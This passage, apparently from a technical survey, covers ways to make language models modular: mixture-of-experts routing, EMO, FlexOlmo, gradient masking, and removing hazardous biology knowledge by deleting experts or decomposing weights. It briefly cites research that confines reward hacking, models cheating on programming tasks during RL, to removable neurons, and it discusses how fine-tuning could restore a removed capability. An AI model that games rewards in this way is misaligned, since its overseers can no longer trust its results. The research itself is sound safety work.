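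Automatic labels for experts can also mislead. In *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026), a program described one expert as predicting verbs of "achievement and overcoming" after words such as "can". The expert did predict verbs after such words, but not only verbs of achievement, and a second program using the label missed about 90% of the expert's tokens. A whole expert may be too large a unit. According to *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026), the neurons that matter inside an expert change with the subject too.

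*How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria, 2026) used ablation to look for modules in Command A+, a model with 218 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer. The researchers chose the 16 experts that the router most favoured for each of six areas: mathematics, code, general reasoning, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. They fixed these groups before switching any off. A group counted as a module if switching it off hurt its own area more than switching off 16 random experts did, and hurt every other area at most a third as much as its own.

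Only the Arabic experts passed the stricter statistical rule. Removing them raised the model's perplexity (a measure of its uncertainty about the next token) on Arabic text from 8.2 to 49. Switching off the mathematics experts lowered the score on a mathematics test by 16 percentage points, but it also lowered the score on a general reasoning test by 11, though these tests had only 25 and 80 questions respectively. The Spanish experts appeared separable on one collection of texts but borderline on another, where removing them also damaged Arabic. Arabic has its own script and vocabulary, which a router can easily detect, whereas mathematics uses parts of the model that other reasoning also uses.

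### Making a document's tokens share experts

If subjects don't emerge as modules on their own, training can encourage them. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, assumed that the tokens in one document usually concern the same subject, and made them share experts:

1. The router computes its probabilities for every token in the document, and the program averages them.
2. The $d$ experts with the highest averages become the document's pool.
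3. Each token chooses its experts from the pool, and the program rescales the pool's probabilities to sum to one.

If $k$ were 1 in the earlier example, an ordinary model would send the token to expert 1. But if the rest of the document favours experts 2 and 3 and the pool has two places, the token has to go to expert 2, whose probability becomes 0.3/0.45, or 0.67. Over many documents, experts that often appear in the same pools learn to handle a subject together, without anyone having to label the subjects. The program also varies $d$ at random so that the model learns to work with groups of different sizes.

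The pools conflict with another part of ordinary training, a loss that keeps all the experts busy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{balance}} = n\sum_i f_i P_i$$

$n$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the share of tokens that expert $i$ receives and $P_i$ is its average probability. With two experts, an even split gives $2(0.25+0.25)=1$, and sending every token to one expert gives 2. Developers often calculate this loss over only a few documents at a time, which pushes the tokens of a single document towards different experts. EMO calculates it over many more documents, so the model can balance the load by sending different documents to different experts.

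The largest EMO model has 14 billion parameters and uses 1 billion of them on each token. Wang and colleagues trained it on a trillion tokens, and trained a standard mixture of the same design on the same data. EMO nearly matched the standard mixture, though they report it as a match. It scored 0.4 points higher on MMLU and 0.8 to 1.9 points lower on the other four sets of tests, and a shorter training run gave the same pattern.

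The difference is much larger when most of the experts are removed. For each subject in MMLU and a harder version of it, the researchers kept only the experts that the router used most on a few examples.

| Experts kept | Standard mixture | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 10 points lost | about 1 point lost |
| 12.5% | about 15 points lost | about 3 points lost |

The complete models score only about 43% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, so a loss of 15 points leaves them about 3 points above guessing. EMO's groups are also easier for people to understand. Clustering tokens by the experts that processed them produced categories such as prepositions and definite articles in the standard model, and health, news reporting and US politics in EMO.

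These results are useful to a company that wants a smaller model for one subject. For the payroll request, engineers would need to run the opposite test, deleting one subject's experts and checking that the skill has gone and everything else still works. Even if 16 experts are enough to answer biology questions, the other 112 may still contain a good deal of biology knowledge. Wang and colleagues suggest switching off groups associated with gambling or adult content in products for children, but they report no such experiment.

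In a first attempt at maintenance, they removed 32 experts, trained them further and put them back. The full model improved, but it did not perform as well as the 32 experts on their own. In an outside test, *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) reduced EMO and a standard mixture-of-experts model to small models without a router. The small model made from EMO started with a perplexity about 87 times lower than the other's and finished 3.61 points ahead after further training.

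### Experts from separate owners

Parts can also correspond to whoever supplied the data. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a model for organisations that want to contribute to a shared system without handing over their documents. Each data owner starts from the same public model with 7 billion parameters and turns it into a mixture of two experts, the public model's feed-forward block and a copy of it. The owner freezes the public expert and the attention heads, and trains only the copy and its row of the router on the private data. Because all the experts were trained alongside the same frozen model, they can later work together.

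Joining them means putting the experts side by side and stacking their router rows. Each row starts as the average of vectors representing the owner's documents, so it already points towards the right kind of text. One difficulty is that each expert has only ever competed with the public one. The designers therefore add a negative bias $b_i$, so that expert $i$ beats the public expert only if

$$r_i \cdot x + b_i > r_{\text{pub}} \cdot x$$

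where $r_i$ and $r_{\text{pub}}$ are the two router rows. The table gives average scores on 24 tasks for a version with public, mathematics, code and educational data.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 |
| Mathematics expert alone | 42.5 |
| Best earlier method of merging | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Joint training, same computation, half the data | 46.3 |
| Joint training, twice the computation, all the data | 51.5 |

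The model that kept the data apart therefore scored 3.7 points lower than the one trained on all of it pooled, although the pooled model also used twice the computation. Without the optional router tuning, learning to coordinate with the public expert raised the average from 38.8 to 46.7. A larger version with seven private datasets and 37 billion parameters averaged 52.4 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model.

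If an owner withdraws, deleting their expert and its router row removes everything the model's weights retained from the private data, because training on that data changed only those two parts. The optional tuning step is a small exception, because it adjusts all the router rows together on public texts chosen for their resemblance to the private ones.

The guarantee covers the removed data, not the model's ability in the subject. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and changed little elsewhere. But the public model, whose training data left out news, scored 76.0 on that task, compared with 80.7 for the complete FlexOlmo, so a model would still be able to write news after a newspaper withdrew its archive.

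The right to withdraw also does not protect the data while the expert is in use. The researchers took 10,000 documents from the mathematics data, gave each model the first 32 tokens of each document and tried ten times to get the continuation. They recovered 1.6% of the documents almost word for word from the mathematics expert alone and 0.7% from FlexOlmo, compared with 0.1% from the public model, which had never seen the documents. For confidential data they recommend differentially private training, which sets a mathematical limit on how much any single document can influence the weights. Anyone who copied the expert before its owner withdrew it would still have the copy.

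Experts may no longer be fully removable after instruction tuning. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) reports that freezing all the shared layers, as FlexOlmo does, works in the main stage of training but not in the later stages. Its method lets each owner change the shared layers too, then averages the owners' versions. Deleting an expert would then leave its owner's contribution in the shared layers.

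### Masking an update

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) controls which weights learn from which data, whereas a router controls which experts run. The network makes its prediction as usual, but during training a mask blocks weight updates outside a chosen region. The mask depends on the data, so text about viruses can update one region and other text can update the rest.

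A model with two weights shows the effect. Let $r$ be an ordinary weight and $f$ a removable one, both starting at 0.2. On a payroll example, the output is $r + f$ and should be 1. With the loss $\tfrac12(r+f-1)^2$, the slope with respect to each weight is $0.4 - 1 = -0.6$. If each training step subtracts half the slope from each weight, one step of ordinary training raises both to 0.5, which makes the output correct. Deleting $f$ then leaves an output of 0.5, so half of the skill remains in $r$.

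With masking, training sets the slope for $r$ to zero, so the first step raises only $f$, to 0.5. The second step raises $f$ to 0.65, and with further steps it approaches 0.8. The finished model gives the right output. Deleting $f$ leaves only $r$, which is still 0.2 because no payroll example has changed it.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed this into selective gradient masking, which treats three kinds of data differently:

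| Data | Prediction uses | Training updates |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | all weights | removable weights only |
| Labelled as other text | ordinary weights only | ordinary weights only |
| Unlabelled | all weights | all weights |

The training in the second row teaches the model to work without the removable weights. The method also masks the gradients of the weights, whereas Cloud and colleagues masked the gradients of activations. Their approach interferes more with the rest of training and lets some of the target knowledge into the ordinary weights.

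### What deletion removed

Cloud and colleagues tried to remove virology from a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed just 20 tokens, including "virus" and "DNA", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the model's loss by 1.69 on virology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion initially did more damage outside virology than within it. The researchers repaired the model with 32 steps of training on ordinary text, then let it relearn from two virology documents. Its loss was still 0.18 above the original level on virology but only 0.03 above it on web text, so the final removal was selective but modest.

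Selective masking was less destructive. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. They compared it with two models trained on filtered data, one without the biology articles and the other also without articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any level of general performance, the masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model. Its loss on other subjects was slightly higher, equivalent to wasting about 5% of the training computation.

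Deleting the removable weights can work better than filtering out articles before training, because labels are imperfect. An article about a medicine can explain a good deal of biology, and a filter that removes only articles labelled as biology lets it through. With masking, much of what the model learns from such text still ends up in the removable weights, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the removable weights have learned from labelled examples, they also help to predict similar unlabelled text, which leaves less error for the other weights to correct.

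Shilov and colleagues measured the effect in small models trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. When they left a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled, about 144 million tokens, the ordinary weights learned about as much Spanish as a normal model would from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. The leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

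Absorption, however, makes it less certain what a module contains. When Cloud and colleagues routed the single token "California" to one dimension of a model's activations, that dimension also came to make "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" more likely. Deleting it would probably impair the model's use of some of those words too.

### How quickly the knowledge comes back

If a skill returns after a few training steps, it was only hidden. Shilov and colleagues retrained their models on a mixture of biology and other text until they predicted biology as well as a model with none removed. The masked model needed 350 steps (92 million tokens of biology), the strictly filtered model also needed 350, and the other filtered model needed 325. A model treated with RMU, which scrambles a finished model's activations on the unwanted subject, needed only 50.

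The comparison with filtering matters most because it suggests that the masked model was relearning biology almost from scratch. Part of its resistance to relearning may come from its slightly lower general ability. In the later stages, it recovered at a similar rate to an undertrained filtered model of equal general ability.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to models with up to 5 billion parameters. Its method, GRAM, adds a small removable block to each layer for each protected subject. An 800-million-parameter version covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The researchers express performance as the share of a normal model's training computation needed to reach the same loss, so 0 means a skill was completely removed and 1 means it was unaffected.

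With complete labels, GRAM came close to filtering on both the removed and the retained subjects, and it took one training run instead of five. Training a separate add-on for each subject after the main training did about as well. When half the labels were missing, GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects and both alternatives scored 0.85, so none removed the subjects completely. After retraining on about half a million tokens, GRAM stayed close to filtering, while an unlearning method applied to the finished model lost most of its effect. Removal was more thorough in larger models, but the researchers trained the two largest sizes only once and did not test whether the separation survives instruction tuning.

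Masking can work in those later stages for a behaviour that appears there. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used masking to confine cheating on programming tasks to removable neurons in models with up to 32 billion parameters.

### Adding removable experts to a finished model

All the designs that build removable parts during pretraining require someone to choose the boundaries before training starts, which a company that buys a finished model cannot do. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) try to move knowledge that a model already has. Their method, REX, adds eight experts to each layer of a mixture-of-experts model, copied from the existing experts that hazardous text uses unusually often. During further training, hazardous text updates only the new experts, and the model processes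 ordinary text without them. The developers then delete the new experts and apply RMU lightly to the remaining model.

Removing the experts from Qwen3.5, a model with 35 billion parameters, lowered its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology from 83.2% to 32.4%, where guessing gives 25%. Putting them back raised it to 80.8%, so the experts hold the knowledge. Removing them also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 82.4% to 77.2%. Across the three models tested, biology and health questions make up 15% of MMLU but accounted for 57% to 75% of the losses on it.

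Removing the new experts accounted for only part of the drop in the hazardous score. On a second model, Intern-S2, it lowered the score from 79.4% to 64.3%, and the RMU step then lowered it to 29.6%. Fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of general instructions raised it back to 55.0%. After the same fine-tuning, Qwen3.5 scored lower, at 42.8%, when treated with both steps, but rose from 44.1% to 78.3% when treated with RMU alone.

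These figures are for fine-tuning done by the developer. Jin and colleagues kept the removable experts attached while the model trained, so that those experts could absorb any hazardous material, and then deleted them. They had also taken the life sciences out of the training data. Someone who downloads the public version doesn't have the removable experts and can train the model on anything, so the comparison with RMU doesn't show how well the removal would withstand a deliberate attempt to reverse it.

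### Skills that cross the boundary

Writing a payroll script takes general programming skill, knowledge of databases and some familiarity with the company's pay records, but only the last belongs in a payroll module. In the two-weight example, suppose that invoice examples also use the ordinary weight $r$ and need an output of 0.6. Training on invoices raises $r$ from 0.2 to 0.6, so the model produces 0.6 on payroll examples even after an engineer deletes $f$, although no payroll example ever changed $r$. Roland and colleagues accept that when a target skill overlaps heavily with wanted ones, no method may be able to separate them cleanly.

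A user can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. If the assistant still knows how to program, an employee could paste in a description of the payroll database and ask for a script. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be vulnerable to this, as filtering is. The company would still need a program outside the model to control access to the payroll records.

Removable parts can also be small enough to suit a request to withdraw one document. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, gave each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles its own combination of 100 neurons from a pool of 8,000 in each layer, alongside 500 that all articles use. Facts found in only one article tend to be stored in that article's neurons, where training on other articles rarely disturbs them, while facts that many articles repeat tend to be stored in the shared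 ones. Switching off an article's neurons removed the facts unique to it and left the shared facts almost unchanged, much as retraining without the article would. This method would not remove a skill that hundreds of documents teach, unless somebody had grouped them as a single source before training.

Removing several parts at once needs its own test. Suppose a model prefers the right answer to a history question by a margin of 3, and removing either its biology part or its chemistry part reduces that margin by 2. The model still answers correctly after either removal, but not after both. Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026), in *Capability-Gated Language Models*, prove that there is no limit to the damage that individually harmless removals can do together. They found such losses in models with 1.7 billion parameters, using a method that restricts parts of a model after its original training.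 Roland and colleagues had better results with GRAM, whose performance on the retained subjects stayed steady when they switched several modules on together.

### Removable without being readable

An engineer can read the fact in a database row before deleting it, whereas a payroll module is a block of numbers. The engineer knows which texts trained the module and can measure what fails without it, but can't look inside to see whether it also holds the rules for overtime or part of the assistant's knowledge of tax. No one can inspect the remaining weights to confirm that nothing about payroll is left there either, which is why relearning tests are so important for these designs.

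The same limit makes such modules poorly suited to the company's other two requests. Changing the warehouse's location to Ghent or raising the number of approvals would mean retraining a module, because there is no line to edit, and nothing guarantees that the module's other contents would stay the same. EMO's experts help an auditor slightly more, because their activity shows roughly which subject the model is treating a text as. Wang and colleagues suggest that a mathematics answer produced by experts for creative writing would deserve a closer look. The auditor would still have to analyze those experts' weights to find out what they computed.

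## Splitting the weights of a trained model into components

Jin and colleagues had to add experts to a trained model before they could delete its knowledge of hazardous biology. But a trained model may already contain separable parts that nobody has located. If so, when a company asks for the ability to write payroll scripts to be removed, an engineer could look for the part responsible, even if nobody reserved a block for it before training.

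### Cutting a classifier by its answers

Software engineers began by splitting trained classifiers. In *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules*, Pan and Rajan (2020) took networks that sort small pictures into classes, such as the ten handwritten digits, and cut each into one module per class. An engineer could then build a new classifier from modules of different networks, or swap one module for another, without retraining. On four standard sets of pictures, the recombined classifiers were at least as accurate as undivided ones.

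*Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules* (2021) applied the idea to larger image networks in three steps. "Concern identification" finds the parts of the network that respond to one class, such as cats. A module made only of those parts would classify every image as a cat, so "tangling identification" restores some of the parts used to recognise other classes. "Modularization" then turns the result into a yes-or-no classifier. This time the recombined modules lost some accuracy in all nine combinations of network and dataset. *Decomposing a Recurrent Neural Network into Modules for Enabling Reusability and Replacement* (2022) reported very small losses for an older kind of language network, including a translator split into one module per target language.

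Later researchers doubted that a network would split well after ordinary training, so *Modularizing while Training* (2023) encouraged the network to form separate modules as it trained. Its modules kept an average of 14.58% of the network's convolution kernels (small tables of weights). But small modules can still work poorly together. *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* (2024) recombined modules from an earlier method that also separated them during training, and accuracy fell by more than 40%.

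*Reusing Convolutional Neural Network Models through Modularization and Composition* (2023) listed transformers as future work. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) tested them in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, and argue that accuracy is too weak a check. Suppose a classifier marks 1,000 orders "pay" or "hold", and 40 of them are borderline. If the recombined modules reverse the decision on 20 of the borderline orders and agree on the rest, they match the original on 98% of all orders but on only half of the borderline ones.

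Lee and colleagues therefore look at the decision boundary, where a tiny change to the input changes the answer. Let $N_\tau$ be the inputs within a distance $\tau$ of the boundary. The recombined modules must satisfy

$$\Pr_{x \in N_\tau}\big[\text{modules and original disagree on } x\big] \le \varepsilon$$

for some small $\varepsilon$. The modules must also overlap little with one another, and each must be smaller than the original, since otherwise ten copies of the whole network would pass. Transformers that classify text largely met this standard, while image classifiers often failed it.

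That is encouraging for language, but splitting a model by class suits a classifier much better than a text generator. A language model's classes are its tokens, so a module for the token "Antwerp" would be used for every sentence that mentions the city. Similarly, a payroll script uses hundreds of tokens that also appear in other programs.

### Separate directions without separate neurons

A function can also be separable without having neurons of its own. Shi and colleagues' example of two features rotated by 45 degrees showed how this can happen, and Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for it in trained networks. They multiply the activation vector $h$ by a table $Q$ and cut the result into three blocks:

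$$Qh = [\,z_A,\ z_B,\ z_{\text{rest}}\,]$$

One block should serve function A, another should serve function B, and the last holds everything else. The researchers tried three levels of constraint on $Q$. At the strictest level, it could only reorder the neurons, so each function needed its own neurons. At the next level, it could rotate the space, and at the loosest, it could apply any reversible linear transformation within set limits.

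For language models, the two functions were syntax and meaning. Saha and colleagues trained $Q$ on pairs of sentences with either the same meaning in different words or the same grammatical template with different content. They then used each block to search for similar sentences in new text. A syntax score of 0 means that the meaning block finds sentences with matching grammar as well as the syntax block does, and a score of 1 means that it never finds them. The meaning score works the other way round. These are the results for one model, counting only the closest match:

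| What $Q$ may do | Syntax score | Meaning score |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder neurons | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Rotate | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Any bounded linear map | 0.94 | 0.66 |

Models with 160 million to 1.5 billion parameters showed the same pattern. The meaning scores may partly reflect shared vocabulary, because paraphrases often use the same words.

A search of this kind shows that the two kinds of information lie in different directions, but not that deleting one block would damage the model's grammar and leave meaning intact. Saha and colleagues tested the effect of deletion only in small recurrent networks trained on simple decision tasks. They used a separation score that is high when each removal harms its own task and spares the other. In one type of network, removing the most specialised neurons gave a score of 0.00 between two tasks, while removing blocks found by rotation gave 0.37 and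 removing blocks found by the looser transformation gave 0.47. This is good evidence that a network can have separable functions without specialised neurons, but the causal test has yet to be done on language models.

### Why activations do not say which weights to change

Saha and colleagues had to choose the two functions beforehand. A sparse autoencoder doesn't require such a choice. It is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions $d_i$ and describes each activation vector with a few of them:

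$$h \approx \sum_i z_i\,d_i, \qquad \text{with most } z_i = 0$$

Researchers work out what a direction represents by reading the texts on which its $z_i$ is large. A transcoder uses a similar dictionary to predict a feed-forward block's output from its input. A cross-layer transcoder also helps predict the outputs of later layers.

Suppose a sparse autoencoder finds a direction for payroll. An engineer can subtract that direction from the activations while the model runs, but many weight matrices contribute to it, and all of them also serve other functions. A transcoder has its own weights for payroll, but they are part of an imitation of the original block, usually a much wider one, so deleting them doesn't change the original model.

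The features in these dictionaries also depend on the dictionary's size. A larger dictionary tends to replace a broad feature with several narrow ones, an effect researchers call feature splitting. In the extreme, a dictionary could hold one entry for every training example and reproduce the activations perfectly without describing any general mechanism.

### Weight tables as sums of simple pieces

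*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes a model's weights using adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), a method from the interpretability company Goodfire and outside collaborators. VPD builds on two earlier methods. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), introduced in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, used components that each took as much memory as the whole model. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) switched to components that were each a small piece of a single weight matrix, and tested them with random ablations, mostly in toy networks.

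VPD writes each weight table $W$ as

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

Each piece has the rank-one form of a ROME edit, with a column $U_c$ and a row $V_c$. The row determines which activations the piece responds to, and the column determines what it adds to the output. There can be more pieces than the table has rows or columns, so the method can separate functions in superposition. $\Delta$ is the part of the table that the pieces leave out.

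Many sets of pieces add up to the same table of weights, so VPD, like APD, looks for simple pieces of which any one input needs only a few. The model should also behave normally when the pieces an input doesn't need are partly or completely removed, in any combination.

To apply these requirements, VPD trains a second network alongside the pieces. This importance network sees the original model's activations and gives every piece an importance $g$ between 0 and 1 at each token. The program then runs the model with each piece multiplied by a mask

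$$m = g + (1-g)\,r$$

where $r$ can be any number from 0 to 1. A piece with importance 1 always stays at full strength, while one with importance 0 can take any strength at all. $\Delta$ always has importance 0, so the model should also work without it. This is stricter than Steerling's treatment of its residual, which ordinarily stays in the sum.

The training loss, with the weightings that Bushnaq and colleagues used, is

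$$\mathcal{L} = 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{random}} + 0.0002\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{imp}} + 0.0001\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{freq}} + 10^7\,\mathcal{L}_{\Delta}$$

- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{random}}$ measures how far the model's predictions move when the program picks each $r$ at random. The measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the same measure after a search for harmful values of $r$. The program adjusts them step by step in the direction that makes the predictions worse.
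- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{imp}}$ adds up $g^p$ over all pieces and averages the total over tokens. The exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings the total closer to a simple count of the pieces in use.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{freq}}$ is $\frac{1}{N}\sum_c s_c \log_2(1+s_c)$, where $s_c$ is the sum of $g^p$ for piece $c$ over the $N$ tokens in a batch. It penalises one piece that many tokens need more than two pieces that share the same work.
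- $\mathcal{L}_{\Delta}$ is the average squared entry of $\Delta$.

### A table with two pieces

For example, a table with the single row $W = (3, -3)$ takes two inputs and outputs one number. The first input is 1 when a text concerns the warehouse, and the second is 1 when it concerns payroll. The table can be split into $A = (3, 0)$ and $B = (0, -3)$. These add up to $W$, so $\Delta$ is zero.

On a warehouse text, the input is $(1, 0)$ and the output is 3, which comes entirely from $A$. $B$ adds nothing at any strength, so $A$ has importance 1 and $B$ has importance 0.

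A text about both subjects has the input $(1, 1)$. $A$ contributes 3 and $B$ contributes −3, so the output is 0. Suppose the importance network wrongly gives both pieces an importance of 0. Removing both also gives an output of 0, so a test that removed every "unimportant" piece at once would show no error. With random masks, the output is $3(r_A - r_B)$ and the average squared error is 1.5. The adversarial search finds $r_A = 1$ and $r_B = 0$, where the output is 3 and the squared error is 9. To remove that error without changing the pieces, training has to raise both importances to 1.

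A rank-one piece may still not be simple enough. In the example, $W$ is itself a single column times a single row, so VPD could leave it whole. In a batch of four warehouse texts and four payroll texts, counting each text as one token, the undivided piece is needed eight times, and $A$ and $B$ are needed four times each. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{imp}}$ is 1 either way, but $\mathcal{L}_{\text{freq}}$ is $\log_2 9$, or 3.17, for the undivided piece and $\log_2 5$, or 2.32, for the pair, so training favours the split. Bushnaq and colleagues added this loss after noticing pieces that did two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the dot product of the activations with the row was positive or negative.

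An unlimited search would reject some good decompositions. In a network with superposition, unused pieces add small errors that mostly cancel out, but such a search could keep all the errors that push in one direction and remove the others. In their evaluations, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the search use the same values of $r$ across a whole batch of texts, which favours flaws that affect many inputs over chance errors on one.

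### How much of the model the pieces reproduce

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. They started with 38,912 possible components across 24 weight matrices, and 9,972 were in use at the end of training. The model needed an average of 205 of them for each token. They did not decompose the token embedding matrix, which holds more than half of the model's parameters.

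The next table shows how well the pieces predict new text without $\Delta$. The last column gives the point in training at which the original model had the same loss.

| What runs | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unneeded pieces at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above zero | 2.94 | 11.8% |

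Together, the pieces account for nearly everything in the tables that VPD decomposed, but the pieces marked as necessary account for much less. Those pieces predict text about as well as the original model did 12% of the way through training, so an auditor who read only them would miss much of what training added later. As a rough comparison, inserting a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features at one layer of GPT-4 reduced that model's performance to the equivalent of 10% of its training.

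The adversarial results are worse. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful masks and 25.3 after 160 steps. The longer search had found combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal ruins the predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues think much greater robustness is possible, but they don't know how robust a decomposition must be for explanations of single predictions to combine into an account of the whole model.

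### The comparison with transcoders

When transcoders trained in the usual way replaced all four feed-forward blocks, they lost more accuracy than VPD did with the same number of active parts. This was partly because transcoders are usually trained to match each block's output, while VPD is trained to match the model's final predictions. When the researchers trained transcoders to match final predictions too, VPD's advantage disappeared, and the best transcoders beat VPD under the conditions they were trained for.

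Those transcoders did badly under other conditions. Some had been trained on activations from the original model. When given such activations, the best of this group increased the loss by only 0.18. When each transcoder instead received activations that earlier transcoders had already altered, the group's increases were about 2.9 to 3.5. VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in every arrangement. Such transcoders would therefore be hard to replace one at a time.

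VPD also avoided feature splitting. When the researchers varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original, VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 each time, by a slightly stricter count than the one above. Transcoders used nearly all the capacity available to them. The pieces were about as easy to interpret as the features of conventionally trained transcoders, judging by how often a language model could spot an unrelated text among those that activated a piece. This result excludes importances below 0.1, which were much noisier.

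### Functions spread across attention heads

An attention head scores an earlier token by comparing a query vector computed from the current token with a key vector computed from the earlier one. A layer stores its heads' query tables together and their key tables together, so one VPD piece can span several heads.

In the second layer of the model, one head directs about 60% of its attention to the previous token, so researchers would normally call it the "previous-token head". VPD found a query piece and a key piece that produce this behaviour in several heads. Ablating the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them, and ablating any other query piece made no visible difference. Removing one head, or replacing it with a program, could therefore leave the others performing part of the function.

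Another query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It works with one key piece that responds to "it" and another that responds mainly to "there" to detect phrases such as "it is" and "there seems". The detector is crude and sometimes connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. An auditor would hope to find specific mistakes like this in the weights.

### The princess and her crown

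Given "The princess lost", the model assigns "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues found that six of the model's components were enough to produce "her", but that they needed 150 for the prediction to also hold under an adversarial search over the other components.

Four of the six pieces carry the information that "princess" is female to the position of "lost", and the other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. Running only these six raises the probability of "her" to 0.895, well above the original model's. But when a search can restore other pieces at harmful strengths, the probability falls below 0.0005. The six are enough to produce the word, but they leave out the computation that suppresses competing predictions.

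With the 150 pieces, the same kind of search lowered the probability only to 0.443, so even this larger set is incomplete. The researchers did not try to understand the whole set, but they confirmed one step by ablating a single piece in the last layer's attention, which changed the model's top prediction to "his".

The six-piece version for the prince prompt contains no clear "male" signal, and running the princess prompt with those six pieces produces "his". The model may therefore default to "his" unless something indicates a woman. This would matter to an auditor looking for gender bias, though the evidence comes from one pair of sentences.

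The difference between 6 and 150 also casts doubt on other short explanations of model behaviour. Researchers who study circuits often find a small set of parts by switching off everything else at once. Bushnaq and colleagues expect many such sets to fail adversarial tests in the same way.

### Editing an emoticon by hand

The most direct test of VPD for maintenance is an attempt to change the model without training. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, by writing "o" after the colon that represents the eyes. Simply writing "o" after every colon would not work, because most colons are not part of emoticons.

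They found six pieces in the third layer's feed-forward block that respond to the eyes of emoticons and hardly to anything else, and edited one of them. The edit keeps the row $V_c$, which recognises the emoticon, and replaces the column $U_c$:

$$U_c \;\rightarrow\; -\alpha\,\frac{u_o}{\lVert u_o \rVert}$$

Here $u_o$ is the output layer's vector for "o", and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is needed because this row gives negative values for emoticons. If the value is −2 and $\alpha$ is 3, the piece now adds 6 units in the direction of "o". ROME has to calculate its key from example texts, but here the decomposition already supplies the row.

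The researchers compared the manual edit with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. They measured how much each method changed the model's predictions for the 20 tokens on either side of an emoticon, and for tokens throughout the dataset where the edited piece was unimportant. With 10 training examples, LoRA changed predictions less than the manual edit near emoticons, but more on the other tokens. With 947 examples, LoRA changed predictions less than the manual edit on both groups of tokens.

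Goodfire's *Paper Summary* says that the edited model turns all emoticons into shocked faces, and acknowledges that the edit still falls short of fine-tuning. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because it measured the probability of "o" only where the edited piece was active and so doesn't show how many emoticons the piece misses. The experiment also used that piece to select LoRA's training examples. A company without a decomposition would have to find its own examples, and even with a decomposition it would have to find the right piece to edit.

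Bushnaq and colleagues say they cherry-picked the emoticon example because a few pieces seemed to deal only with emoticons. The warehouse's address and the payroll skill might not have pieces of their own. The researchers describe how an engineer might erase knowledge of biology by masking the pieces that matter only in biological texts, but they did not try it. They also did not test whether a removed ability would return after a little retraining, or what happens after hundreds of edits.

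### Scale, cost and repeatability

The decomposed model is tiny by current standards, but decomposing it took a lot of computation. The dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues list imply that the importance network has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it analyses. It was trained on about 13 billion tokens, and the original model on 52 billion. If computation grows in proportion to parameters times tokens, training the importance network alone took about twice as much computation as training the original model. The adversarial search adds several more runs of the model at every step.

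Larger models will probably need larger importance networks and longer searches. Decomposing a model only for a chosen set of texts, such as the company's purchasing documents, might reduce the computation enough to make a narrow edit practical, but it would not find a payroll skill that the model never uses on those texts.

Running VPD again with a different random starting point also gives different pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each piece to its closest counterpart in another run and scored their similarity, with 1 meaning a perfect match. The average was 0.48 for the columns, 0.52 for the rows and 0.28 for whole pieces, compared with 0.01 for whole pieces before training. Transcoders with their usual training scored 0.81, and cross-layer transcoders scored 0.61. When trained on final predictions instead, they scored 0.44 and 0.35 respectively.

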